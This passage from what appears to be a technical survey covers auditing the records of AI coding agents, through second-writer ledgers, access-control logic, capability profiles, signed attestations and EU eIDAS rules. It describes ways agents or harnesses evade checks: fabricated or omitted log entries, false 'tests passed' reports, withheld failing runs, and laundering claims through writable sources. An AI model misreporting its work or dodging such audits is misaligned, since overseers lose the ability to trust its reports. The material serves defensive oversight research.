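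In a separate test, each reader judged whether a record had been altered. The researchers copied 115 records and made a single omission, rewrite or fabrication in each copy. They refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both side by side. Twenty people also took the test, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

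| Reader | Named the fault | Called its evidence corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | not comparable | not tested | not tested | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault, although they managed it in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code. But they overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even under a generous standard that treated any tool output recorded by the harness as corroboration. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but it still missed half of the alterations.

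Omissions were particularly hard to spot. The researchers returned to the aider runs and asked two of the models directly whether each record was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful. It rejected all 14 records with an added sentence. A clean omission doesn't create the inconsistencies with the rest of the record that an invented entry can.

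These are not the latest models, and newer ones would probably catch more of the rewrites and fabrications. In the study by Yang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-6 Astra did well at finding unfaithful claims. But the lemma applies to any reader when an omission leaves the record looking the same as an honest one.

### Comparing two records of the same run

The alternative is a *second writer*, a party that neither the worker nor its harness controls and that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one into the sandbox where their agents ran. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so separate software logged both. It recorded every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed, in a log the harness could not write to.

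A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. The harness had omitted any message that appeared only in the ledger, and had fabricated or rewritten any that appeared only in its own record. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods that aider's hash chain had missed, and also revealed SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

The comparison needs a rule for splitting each harness's file into messages and a list of exemptions for text the harness legitimately writes itself. Adjusting these after seeing the results would make the error rates look better than they are. The most convincing test therefore used 84 runs with GPT-5.5 for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance. The held-out records in the table came from earlier runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

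| Alterations reported | GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | Held-out records, five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 29 of 30 | 43 of 44 |
| Rewrites | 16 of 17 | 28 of 28 |
| Fabrications | 19 of 19 | 38 of 43 |
| Total | 64 of 66 | 109 of 115 |
| Clean records wrongly flagged | 0 of 84 | 1 of 115 |

The result of one false alarm on the held-out records is too favourable, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The result of zero false alarms on the 84 GPT-5.5 records does not have this problem. The program did report missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. The program also flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with the ledger from a different task, so the rules were not simply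 too lax to flag anything.

In a harder test, Dai and colleagues gave the attacker, a language model, the rules and the ledger and had it try to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused genuine text from the record succeeded. The researchers then tightened the rule, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in a second round. But on one harness it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records that the original rule had passed.

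The mechanical comparison seems to matter as much as the second record. When model readers simply received the ledger as further material, their success at naming the fault in the original 140 runs changed by two points or less. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped readers find alterations.

### Events that the second writer does not see

A second writer helps only with events that pass through it. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic doesn't contain it. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was a rewrite of this output.

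A harness can also give false results to the model itself. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed, both in its record and to the model. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result and matched the harness's record. The process log exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the test program had ended with an error code, and it raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. A second writer should therefore record events where they happen, because one further along may record only what the harness passed on.

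The services that an agent calls are well placed to sign a record of those calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives and publish it in encrypted form. The agent cannot forge these receipts, but if it never calls a participating service, there is no receipt. An owner who retrieves ten valid receipts also can't tell whether there are more. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond, but services have little incentive to do it, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

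Numbering log entries can reveal some of the gaps. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording multi-agent systems in which observers outside the agents number every model call, tool call and message between agents as it passes. If an entry is deleted, its number is missing from the sequence, but traffic that avoids the observers never gets a number, so the numbering can't reveal that it is missing.

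Auditors can also compare the records with a list of events that should have occurred. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, defines coverage as

C = M / N

where N is the number of expected events and M is the number of those with a validated record. Suppose that the production servers show 40 deployments and the worker's log contains 38 of them. Coverage is then 38/40, or 95%. If the auditor had taken N from the worker's log, the result would have been 38/38, a perfect score that conceals both missing deployments. Even a genuine 100% covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to expect.

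### Privacy, storage and a shared operator

Wider coverage increases the risk to privacy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose private records and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. It calls for limits on what a log is used for, who may read it and how long it is kept. The ledger in the sandbox is an extreme case, since it holds the full text of every exchange with the model. The mail gateway could record much less, because the auditor needs only each email's recipient, attachment hash, time and the program that sent it. Zhao et al. therefore recommend that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule requires.

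Encryption is a partial solution. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can reveal three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This works as long as the operator chooses what to disclose, but if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

Storage and speed are smaller problems. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues found that the ledger needed about 1.08 times as much space as the harnesses' own records. But their implementation used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their entire file at every step and the ledger saved every copy. Logging added about a millisecond per model call.

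A more serious problem is that whoever operated the sandbox also owned the database and could have rewritten the ledger, even though the sandbox prevented the harness from writing to it or bypassing it. The researchers therefore obtained OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This is good evidence that nobody had altered the record of model traffic, but the provider has no record of the processes on the operator's machine. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. If the same company makes the harness and hosts the model, its copies are not an independent check on the harness's maker.

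*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit's independence by who conducts it, which technology the auditor runs on and where the evidence comes from. If two agents run on the same underlying model and confirm each other's work, they count as one opinion.

How much independence is enough depends on who needs convincing. In the email case, different teams within one firm export the three logs. That may be enough for the firm's own gate, which is meant to catch the agent's mistakes. But a client whose document went to the press has to consider that the same firm controls all three logs.

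## Deciding which source may establish which fact

Even a record that the worker cannot alter is of little use to the gate without rules for which source may establish which fact. Computer scientists formalized such rules around 1990, and recent proposals for AI agents use much the same idea.

### The logic of "says", "speaks for" and "controls"

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1992), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, set out a logic for deciding whether to grant a request. (Abadi and Lampson, two of the four authors, also worked on the 1991 paper on statements and quotations described earlier.) A *principal* in this logic is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. Three expressions do most of the work:

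| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says s | Principal A asserts the statement s |
| A speaks for B | Whatever A says, B says too |
| A controls s | If A says s, then s is true: (A says s) → s |

"Says" is a technical term here that covers a signed file as well as a typed command. Whoever writes "A controls s" into a policy has decided to believe A about s, so "controls" expresses trust rather than power.

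Let T be the CI service, K its public key, and "passed" the statement that the tests passed for this build. The gate can then reason as follows:

1. K speaks for T (from the gate's list of registered keys)
2. K says passed (the signature verifies with K)
3. T says passed (from 1 and 2)
4. T controls passed (from the policy)
5. passed (from 3 and 4)

If the key is not on the gate's list, the gate can derive line 1 from a certificate in which a certification authority C says "K speaks for T". The gate also needs a rule that C controls such statements. Under that rule, the gate trusts C only about who owns which key.

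Now suppose the worker, W, makes the statement itself. The gate can verify W's signature and conclude "W says passed", but it cannot derive "passed" from this, because the policy contains no rule that "W controls passed". This is true even if the worker is honest and the tests did pass.

More often, the worker reports what the service said:

W says (T says passed)

Abadi and colleagues call this W *quoting* T. To remove the outer layer, the gate would need the rule "W controls (T says passed)", which means trusting the worker to quote the service accurately. This requires less trust than letting the worker judge its own work, but it is still unnecessary when the service can sign. Nidus, the development system described earlier, accidentally relied on workers to quote accurately through its "witness" field.

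If the worker instead hands over the service's signed statement, the gate has "K says passed" and can complete the five-line derivation, which does not mention the worker.

### Delegation carries no extra authority

A CI service, T, may run its tests on rented machines and let one of them, M, speak for it. If M signs a statement that the tests passed and that a manager approved the change, then T says both things, by the definition of "speaks for". But T controls only the test result, so the gate can derive "passed" but not "approved". *Calculi for Access Control*, a set of lecture slides by Abadi, gives the same derivation for permission to delete two files, where the principal behind the request controls only one of them.

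In general, if A speaks for B and B controls s, then A controls s. Delegation therefore passes on all of the delegating party's authority, but no more. The rented machine can now establish every fact that the CI service can, including those unrelated to its job. Abadi and colleagues limit this with *roles*. The service can act as "T as test runner", and the policy can trust T in that role on fewer statements.

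Designers must also decide whether a principal may appoint its own delegates. Under the *hand-off axiom*, A speaks for B whenever B says so. Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt the axiom in general because B may be a group. Any member of a group speaks for it, so any member could then admit new ones. In a group of authorized approvers, a single careless approver could make the worker an approver too. Abadi's slides show that the axiom is a theorem in a later logic, so a system's designers have to check which logic they are using.

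Another harmless-looking axiom is that every true statement counts as said by everyone. Abadi points out that, in classical logic, if A says something false, then A also says a contradiction, and therefore says everything. Under this axiom, a CI service that wrongly reported one pass would also count as having reported full test coverage, and the gate would have to accept it. A logic for sources that sometimes make mistakes has to avoid this consequence.

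The idea of "controls" goes back to a slightly earlier logic for checking the protocols by which computers establish each other's identity. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, called it *jurisdiction* and gave this rule:

P believes (Q controls X) and P believes (Q believes X) ⇒ P believes X

Their example is a server that other computers trust to generate good encryption keys. The rule requires P to know that Q believes X now. A signed message shows only that Q once said X, so P must also establish that the message is fresh. The 1992 calculus leaves time out, so its derivation would be equally valid with a test result from last year. A gate based on that calculus needs a separate freshness check.

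The full calculus is also too expressive for direct use. Abadi and colleagues note that no program can decide in every case whether a formula in the calculus is valid, although the restricted problems that arise in practice can be decidable. Engineers therefore tend to use something simpler, such as a table listing which properties each source may establish.

### Capability profiles

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes such a table for AI agents that produce software, firmware and circuit boards. The design is called the Assurance Spine. Every source has a *capability profile*, a list of the properties that its evidence may establish, which the source itself cannot edit. Each piece of evidence e names the claim it supports, its result (pass, fail, error or unknown) and the properties it is meant to establish. For evidence with a passing result, the gate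 trusts only the properties that appear on both lists:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here Cap(source(e)) is the source's capability profile, and ∩ keeps what the two sets have in common. Koch gives four examples of properties that a source cannot establish, whatever its output contains:

- A unit test, which checks a small piece of code, cannot establish that a person with the necessary authority approved anything.
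- A static analyser, which examines code without running it, cannot establish that anyone has validated the product for its intended use.
- A review by a language model cannot establish organizational independence. A second model call with a different prompt does not change this.
- A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, cannot establish that the product meets its requirements.

A claim c has a set of required properties, Req(c). The evidence is sufficient only if passing items together cover all of them:

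Req(c) ⊆ the union of TrustedProps(e) over all passing evidence e that supports c

The items that support c must also not report a failure or error that contradicts it. Without this second condition, a team could run an unreliable test ten times and submit the one pass alongside nine failures.

Suppose that the claim "this build is ready to deploy" requires two properties, "tests passed" and "human authority". The gate receives the following evidence:

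| Evidence | Properties it claims | Properties in the source's profile | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI run, pass | Tests passed, human authority | Tests passed, coverage measured | Tests passed |
| Code review, pass | Human authority | Human authority | Human authority |

The two items together cover both requirements under the formula. But Koch's strict version rejects any item that claims a property outside its source's profile, so it discards the whole CI run and the claim fails. The 1992 logic would keep the test result and ignore the rest. Strict rejection loses some valid evidence, but a CI run that claims human authority suggests a misconfiguration or an attempt at manipulation, and somebody should look at it before deployment.

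The condition on failures is weak when the worker carries the evidence, because the formula covers only evidence that reaches the gate. A worker whose goal is to deploy has an incentive to deliver the pass and withhold the nine failures. Every signature would still be valid and every property would still be within its profile. This is the same completeness problem as in the email example. The gate can avoid it by querying the CI service directly or by requiring a signed statement that covers all the runs for that build.

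The result also depends on how carefully the properties are named. A CI service can establish "tests passed", but "requirement satisfied" covers much more. A profile that let the CI service establish the second property would treat a passing test suite as proof that the feature does what the customer asked for. The intersection would not catch this, because the error is in the profile.

Koch compared the public documentation of ten coding-agent platforms, six products for code quality and governance, and various other tools up to September 2026. Many could block an action or require approval, but none documented the full combination that Koch proposes, which includes rules for which source may establish which property. The review was not exhaustive, and Koch was arguing for a new design. A reference implementation of that design shows that a program can apply the rules consistently, but nobody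 has yet measured whether they prevent errors in real development.

### Authority by step in in-toto

Established schemes already contain parts of such a table. in-toto, a framework for securing software production, keeps its version in a signed file called the *layout*. In it, the project owner lists the steps from source code to finished product and the public keys that may sign evidence of each step. The party that carries out a step, called a *functionary*, signs a record of it. According to the documentation in in-toto's code repository, the verifying program checks that the owner signed the layout, that the layout has not expired and that an authorized functionary signed each step. A record of the packaging step would therefore fail verification if it were signed with a key authorized only for testing. The program also checks the commands used in each step and the files that went into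 and came out of it.

But a functionary signs evidence of its own work, so in the terms used here it is a worker. If an AI agent holds the key for the testing step, in-toto will verify a signed self-report. The *in-toto security self-assessment* from CNCF, an industry foundation for open-source infrastructure, explains that a layout also defines how the files of different steps connect. This can expose a file that changed between two steps, but not a test result that the agent invented, because no later step depends on that result being true. The owner can solve the problem by giving the testing key to the CI service instead of the agent.

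### Grades of attestation in EU law

European Union law grades both the sources of a fact and the parties that may sign statements about it. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, originally covered electronic identification, signatures and similar services. A 2024 amendment added attestations of *attributes*, which are characteristics, qualities, rights or permissions of a person or object, such as a professional licence.

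The amended regulation defines an *authentic source* as a repository or system that provides attributes and that counts as their primary source, or that law or administrative practice recognizes as authentic. A public body or a private entity may be responsible for it. An attestation's legal effect depends on who issued it:

| Attestation | Issuer | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any provider | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status |
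| Qualified | A provider to which a supervisory body has granted qualified status | Same as a lawful paper attestation |
| Public-body | The public body responsible for the authentic source, or one designated to act for it | Same as a lawful paper attestation, and every member state must recognize it as a public-body attestation |

Under the regulation, an ordinary attestation is therefore admissible but carries no guaranteed weight. A court or business may still find it convincing.

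A qualified provider can check an attribute against the authentic source and sign the result without keeping the register itself. Member states must make such electronic checks possible for at least eleven kinds of attribute, including age, nationality, professional qualifications and public licences, where these rely on authentic sources in the public sector. In the terms of the logic, the provider quotes the register, and the law gives the quotation the same effect as a paper certificate. The gate denied the worker this authority, but the provider, unlike the worker, operates under supervision and can be held liable for its errors. If a qualified provider breaches its obligations and causes damage, the European Union's amending regulation presumes intent or negligence unless the provider proves otherwise. With other providers, the person who suffered the damage has to prove intent or negligence.

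For a public-body attestation, the certificate supporting the signature must identify the authentic source and the law that makes the body responsible for that source. The Commission must also publish a signed, machine-readable list of these bodies. A gate could look up the legal basis of a source's authority automatically, which few other schemes allow.

Much of this is not yet in operation. Member states must offer citizens a digital wallet, an app for storing and presenting attestations, by 24 December 2026, and some private services must accept it a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Two months before the first deadline, only Italy, Greece and Denmark described themselves as ready, and the Commission's trust list was empty, as El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported. Biometric Update's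 *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* adds that the Commission's dashboard did not yet list any certified national wallets. One industry executive expected the formal certification requirements to take until late 2027.

### Certificates for a domain of knowledge

*Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes a similar hierarchy for the data that AI agents obtain through tools. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and this version was due to expire on 2 September 2026. It addresses what Bondar calls *semantic laundering*, in which an agent receives poorly supported data through a trusted interface and then trusts the data.

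A root authority would certify subordinate authorities for health, law, weather and so on. These would audit individual sources, such as a federal court records service or a government weather service, and issue each a certificate for a particular *epistemic domain*, meaning a bounded field of knowledge. The recommended maximum validity is one year, with a new audit at each renewal. Bondar expresses the result as a *warrant*, the standing that a response r receives because of its source s:

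W(r) = W_institutional(s, D) if r comes with a valid certificate for source s in domain D

W(r) = 0 otherwise

The authorities certify sources and never judge individual responses. Bondar argues that anyone who certified content would have to judge its meaning each time, and that their "certified" label would become a new way to launder data. Auditing a source at registration also takes far less work than reviewing every response.

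The draft's ten domains are much broader than Koch's properties. "Pharmacology" covers both drug data and interactions, so a certificate for it does not distinguish a database that reliably lists interactions from one that is also reliable on doses. Bondar acknowledges that the scheme does not protect against a mismatch between the domain and the question, or against a source that is wrong. A gate would still need its own rule, for example that only the interactions database may clear a prescription for interactions.

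The draft also describes how an agent can borrow a registered source's authority by writing a statement into it, then querying it and receiving its own words back with a valid signature. Bondar ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. It found no such loop in 286 states when agents could not influence the sources, but found one after three steps when they could. One remedy is to give agents read-only access. If an agent has to write to a source, the source can record who wrote each entry, so that the agent's own entries carry no warrant when it reads them back. Alternatively, an institution can review the entries before they count.

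### Registers that make a fact so

In the logic, the statement "T controls passed" can be false, as it is when the CI service reports a pass but the tests did not pass. For some sources, though, a rule guarantees that what they say is true.

A *constitutive register* makes the facts it records true. If the law treats a licence as valid exactly while the register lists it as valid, the entry cannot be wrong. A *reporting source* describes facts that do not depend on it, so it can be wrong, as when a sensor reads 4°C but the cold store is warmer.

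| | Constitutive register | Reporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Why the gate may infer s from "A says s" | A rule makes s true when the register lists it | The source is usually accurate |
| What a missing entry means | Normally that the fact does not hold | Nothing, unless the source records every case |
| What counts as an error | An entry that the registrar had no good reason to make | A statement that does not match the world |
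| Who can put it right | The registrar, or a court | Whoever can observe the world again |

If a clerk suspends the wrong physician's licence, a gate that refuses the physician's prescription is still acting correctly, because the licence really is suspended. The suspension is unjust, but the physician has to appeal it to the registrar. Improving the gate would not help, and neither would checking a second copy of the licence register, which would only repeat the suspension. If a sensor reads 4°C in a store that is at 12°C, however, the gate's decision to release the vaccines is wrong, and correcting the reading afterwards will not save them. A second sensor could have exposed the error.

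The European Union's regulation covers both statements that change a fact and statements that report one. Revoking a qualified attestation ends its validity at that moment, and nobody can restore it. A qualified time stamp reports when some data existed. It has only a legal presumption of accuracy, so someone with better evidence can probably still challenge the date.

A register can be constitutive for some properties and only report others. A medical register may determine who holds a licence but merely report the physician's address. In the deployment example, an approval exists because a reviewer recorded it in the code-review system, so that system is close to constitutive for "two approvals", but not for "two people read the code carefully", which it cannot detect.

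Many online services that answer questions about licences use a copy of the official register, which only reports what the register contained when the copy was made. A qualified provider's attestation is also a report. A capability profile should therefore record whether the source makes the fact true or only reports it, and whether the gate is reading the original or a copy.

### Who decides which sources have authority?

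The proposals differ on who should write these rules. In Bondar's scheme, a central hierarchy certifies the sources, preferably under a consortium or standards body. Other schemes rely on agreements between organizations, or leave the decision to each *relying party*, the person or organization that acts on the statement.

A central registry helps most when the parties are strangers. A hospital in Spain cannot investigate every foreign medical register, but it can consult a common list. A registry can also withdraw a compromised source for everyone at once. But it has to use categories that suit all its users, which is probably why Bondar's domains are so broad. It can also take a long time to build, as the slow start of the European wallets shows.

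The logic shows that a central registry cannot remove the decision entirely. Let R be the registry. The gate can derive the CI service's authority as follows:

R says (T controls passed)

R controls (T controls passed)

Therefore, T controls passed.

The second line cannot come from the registry, since it states why the gate should believe the registry. Each relying party has to adopt it for itself. Burrows and colleagues warn that the meaning of such nested grants depends on where the words "for every" appear. For example, a registry that may appoint a source for each fact separately has a different power from one that may only declare that source an authority on all facts at once.

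Agreements suit organizations that already do business together. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system from their company, ChainIT, in which each organization sets its own policy and contracts allocate responsibility among the participants. The system grades evidence by whether it comes from an authoritative source, a qualified third party or the institution itself, and records what each source does and does not prove. A policy's author can use these records to see where another source is necessary. The paper also states that "an agent is a subject of authority, not a source of it," meaning that an agent can receive permission to make a payment but cannot create that permission.

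The EU's eIDAS regulation does not apply to services used only within closed systems that a defined set of participants has agreed on, so a group of firms can decide for itself whose test results count. The EU can also recognize providers from a non-EU country through an agreement with that country. The drawback of agreements is that every new partner has to join or negotiate one.

MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, gives the decision to the relying party. xChk is an identity provider, a service that confirms who users are when they log in elsewhere. Many such services report a single level of assurance. xChk instead passes on a portfolio of separate proofs, such as a government identity check, a company login or a hardware key, and each website applies its own function:

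P: sets of proofs → {Accept, Reject}

A bank can require a government identity check and a hardware key, while a discussion forum can accept a company login. xChk checks the proofs but leaves the bank or forum to decide whether they are enough, so the decision rests with the party that bears the loss if it is wrong. That party must also understand the sources, and a small business may not know how far to trust a particular identity check. There is little practical evidence so far, since MacGuire documents only one website that uses the service.

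In xChk, users also choose which proofs to disclose. This works well when every proof counts in the user's favour, because omitting one can only weaken the case. It would be dangerous in the deployment example, where omitting a failed test strengthens the case. Even xChk has evidence that can count against the user, such as a failed live check, and a website that does not require this check would not detect that it was missing. A relying party that writes its own policy therefore has to specify which evidence it requires as well as which it accepts.

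These approaches can work together. A central register can establish that a medical board is responsible for licences, a contract can settle who pays if the board's data service is wrong, and a hospital can still decide that a licence alone is not enough for a controlled drug. EU law already partly divides the work this way, since it fixes the grades centrally but makes relying parties responsible for validating the attestations they receive. For internal facts such as test results, a central register would add little, and the owner of the gate is usually the right person to write the rule.

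The worker agent must not be able to change the table, no matter who writes it. If it could add "human authority" to the CI service's profile, it would not need to forge a signature. Koch therefore places the profiles in versioned registries outside the agent's control, and in-toto has the project owner sign the layout. Both measures assume that whoever controls the registries or signs the layout is honest and competent. Koch lists compromised registries among the threats the design cannot withstand.

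### Sorting claims by their grounds

An alternative is to classify a claim by how someone could know it. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, takes this approach from classical Indian epistemology, in which *pramāṇa* means a means of valid knowledge. An agent attaches one of four types to each important claim, and a function called verify() checks it in the corresponding way:

| Type of claim | Ground | Check |
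|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observation or structured record | Fetch the record and compare the value |
| Inference | Earlier claims | Repeat the reasoning |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Compute the similarity again |
| Citation | An authoritative source | Fetch the source and check that the quotation is faithful |

Checking a claim against its source gives a result of "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For measurements and citations, the same claim and source always give the same result. Inferences and analogies may need a language model as the judge, and its verdict can change between runs. An auditor can then see the model's input and output, but may not be able to reproduce the output.

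This classification separates claims that are easy to conflate in a table of sources. A single report from a CI service may contain both "225 tests passed", which is a measurement, and "the feature is ready", which is an inference from it. The agent in the earlier plugin example went wrong in moving from the measurement to the inference. With typed claims, the gate could accept the measurement and require separate support for the inference.

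But grounds cannot replace source authority. An agent could publish "tests passed" on a page it controls and cite that page. The quotation would be faithful, so verify() would return "verified". Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol makes such fabrication observable but does not prevent it, and leaves the authority of sources to other mechanisms. The protocol also assumes that the registry of sources is honest. The same problem arises when an agent describes its own abilities. Kadaboina treats this description as a citation with weak grounding, because the agent is its own source. A third party's test of the agent is treated as a measurement with strong grounding. Although one is a citation and the other a measurement, the difference in strength comes from who supplied the evidence.

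An analogy can also count as "verified" despite a very low similarity score, because when no score was recorded, any score the computation produces is enough. Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a recorded score and reject analogies without one.

The two classifications work best together. A capability profile could allow the CI service to establish measurements of test results but not inferences about readiness, and allow a licence register to establish a licence's status but not the quality of the holder's work. The gate would then check the ground of each claim as well as its source, but somebody would have to maintain a longer table.

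## How an attestation is built and who signs it

A rule that only the CI service may establish test results is useful only if the gate can recognize a genuine result from that service. This depends on which data the service signs and who else can use its key.

### The fields of a test result

In the deployment example by Salfeld-Nebgen, the gate issues a random identifier for each request, and the worker passes it to every source it contacts. The CI service returns an *envelope* with five fields. The fifth is a signature over the other four, and the gate rejects any envelope without a valid signature. The table shows what a dishonest worker could do if the signature didn't cover one of those four fields.

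| Field | Value in the example | Attack if the signature leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ci_pipeline | Relabel a statement from another source that uses the same key |
| Request identifier | int-7f3a | Reuse a pass from an earlier request |
| Expiry | 23 June 2026, 12:05 UTC | Move the date and submit an old result |
| Payload | Tests passed, coverage 94.2% | Turn a failure into a pass or raise the coverage |

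The request identifier stops a worker from submitting last week's genuine pass when a new change fails its tests. The attestation also needs an expiry, because the worker could open a request, obtain a pass and wait three months before using it. A short expiry limits that delay, but the facts can still change before it runs out.

The gate uses the source field to look up the public key, so if the worker relabels the scanner's statement as the CI service's, the gate tries the wrong key and verification fails. Relabeling works only where two sources share a key. For example, a company might use one key for both its main CI service and an experimental copy with weaker tests. Signing the source name prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

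Because nobody can predict the identifier, the gate can also verify that the CI service signed after the request began. The tests may have run before the request. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out that signed values can be much older than the signature, and they make the signer responsible for checking that the values are still current.

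A more serious gap in the example is that the payload doesn't name the version of the code. A worker could have the CI service test version A under int-7f3a and then ask the gate to deploy version B under the same identifier, and all four fields would still be genuine. The identifier prevents this only if the gate recorded the version when it issued the identifier and the CI service tested exactly that version. It is simpler to put the digest of the tested build in the payload, as described earlier. Salfeld-Nebgen's prescription example has the same problem, since its payload reports that the interaction check was clear but names neither the patient nor the drug.

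### Why the bytes need a fixed form

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and the same data can have many byte sequences. The envelope is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, in which these two lines mean the same thing:

`{"tests_passed": true, "coverage": 94.2}`

`{"coverage":94.20,"tests_passed":true}`

The two lines differ in order, spacing and how the number is written, so their digests differ too, and a signature made for the first fails on the second. If a program reformatted the JSON on its way to the gate, the gate would refuse it. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) solves this with a *canonical form*, a single agreed way to write each piece of data. The signer and the verifier both convert the data to this form before hashing it, so the data can be sent in any layout.

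Some data has no safe canonical form. If a payload contained "tests_passed" twice, first as false and then as true, one program might read the first value and another the second. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a protocol for signing the responses of hosted language models, does not allow objects with repeated names to be successfully attested. The alternative to canonicalizing data is to sign the exact bytes and require everyone to pass them on unchanged, which is simpler but fails if anyone reformats them.

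AEX also puts a label in front of the data before hashing it, using different labels for requests, responses and other kinds of object. Without labels, an attacker might be able to present a signature on one kind of object as a signature on another. Salfeld-Nebgen's envelope has no such label, so its sources should not use their keys to sign anything else.

### Where the signing key can sit

What a valid signature shows about an event depends on who can use the key and what that party could observe.

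| Key holder | What the signature shows | Outside party the gate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The worker made this claim | None |
| Harness, or a proxy beside it | This software recorded this call and this reply | None, if the worker's operator runs the software |
| Operator's platform, such as a build service | The platform ran this job | The hosting company, if there is one |
| Service that received the action | The service received this request and gave this answer | That service |
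| Institution that holds the fact | The institution's records contain this fact | That institution |

A worker's signature helps assign responsibility for a claim, since the worker's operator can't easily deny later that the worker made it. The signature doesn't make the claim more accurate.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, describes a typical design on the harness side. A wrapper around the agent's tools records each call and sends the details to a separate local service, which signs a receipt:

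receipt = (action ID, tool, hash of the arguments, hash of the result, time, signature)

The agent never holds the key, but the signing service has no information beyond what the wrapper sends it. Anyone who controls the wrapper can have false receipts signed without stealing the key. Gupta argues that no action can go undetected because every valid call passes through the wrapper, but this holds only if the agent has no other way to act.

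The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) is closer to the events it records. It runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools, signs its own record of what passes between them, and removes the signing keys from the settings that the tools inherit. It distinguishes calls that a tool rejected before running them, calls that ran and failed, and calls during which the tool crashed. In a test of 40 calls, ten for each of these outcomes and ten successes, it classified every call correctly.

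Maxwell acknowledges the proxy's limits. An agent with direct access to a command line can bypass it. Another program under the same user account may be able to read a key file, so the proxy needs its own account. If a tool falsely reports success, the proxy signs a receipt for the false report.

The receiving service is better placed to sign because it can check whether it carried out the action. Figuera compared seven other receipt systems. The acting agent signs in one of them, and a platform, proxy or gateway on the operator's side signs in five. In the seventh, Signet, the called server also signs with its own key, although Figuera does not credit Signet for this in the comparison table.

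In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, a receipt contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts these with the encryption key of the agent's owner, which it finds in the access token the agent presents, and then signs the encrypted package. The token's issuer signed the token, so the agent cannot substitute another key.

Someone who steals a service's key can sign receipts with any date. Sello therefore checks when a public log recorded the receipt, which the thief cannot backdate. It accepts receipts logged before the key's revocation date, so the service's genuine earlier receipts stay valid, but so do forgeries logged between the theft and that date.

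A service can also invent a receipt or report an old event again, alone or together with the agent's operator. Figuera suggests looking for matching receipts from other services that took part in the same action. This helps with a purchase that involves a shop, a bank and a courier, but many actions involve only one service.

The log's own signature has a narrower meaning. Receipts from such logs can show that a log contains a particular statement, but not that the statement is true. According to slides from the IETF (2026), a standard format for these receipts took effect on 30 June 2026 as RFC 9942. An IETF draft on agents' actions proposes an independent custodian for the records, but a custodian still depends on others for the information it records.

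Unlike a receipt, an institution's signature can cover facts that existed before the agent did anything. A pharmacy's receipt can show that it received a prescription, but only the licence register can confirm that the prescriber is licensed. The bank that carries out a payment also keeps the ledger, so one signature can serve both purposes.

### SLSA and the key on the build platform

Software producers have already had to move signing keys to where the people whose work is being signed can't reach them. The levels in the Build track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) concern *provenance*, a statement of who built a software package, by what process and from what source.

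| Level | Provenance | Effort needed to forge it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Not required | Not applicable |
| L1 | The build platform generates it, possibly without a signature | Trivial |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs it | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | As L2, but the build steps cannot reach the signing key | Exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most attackers |

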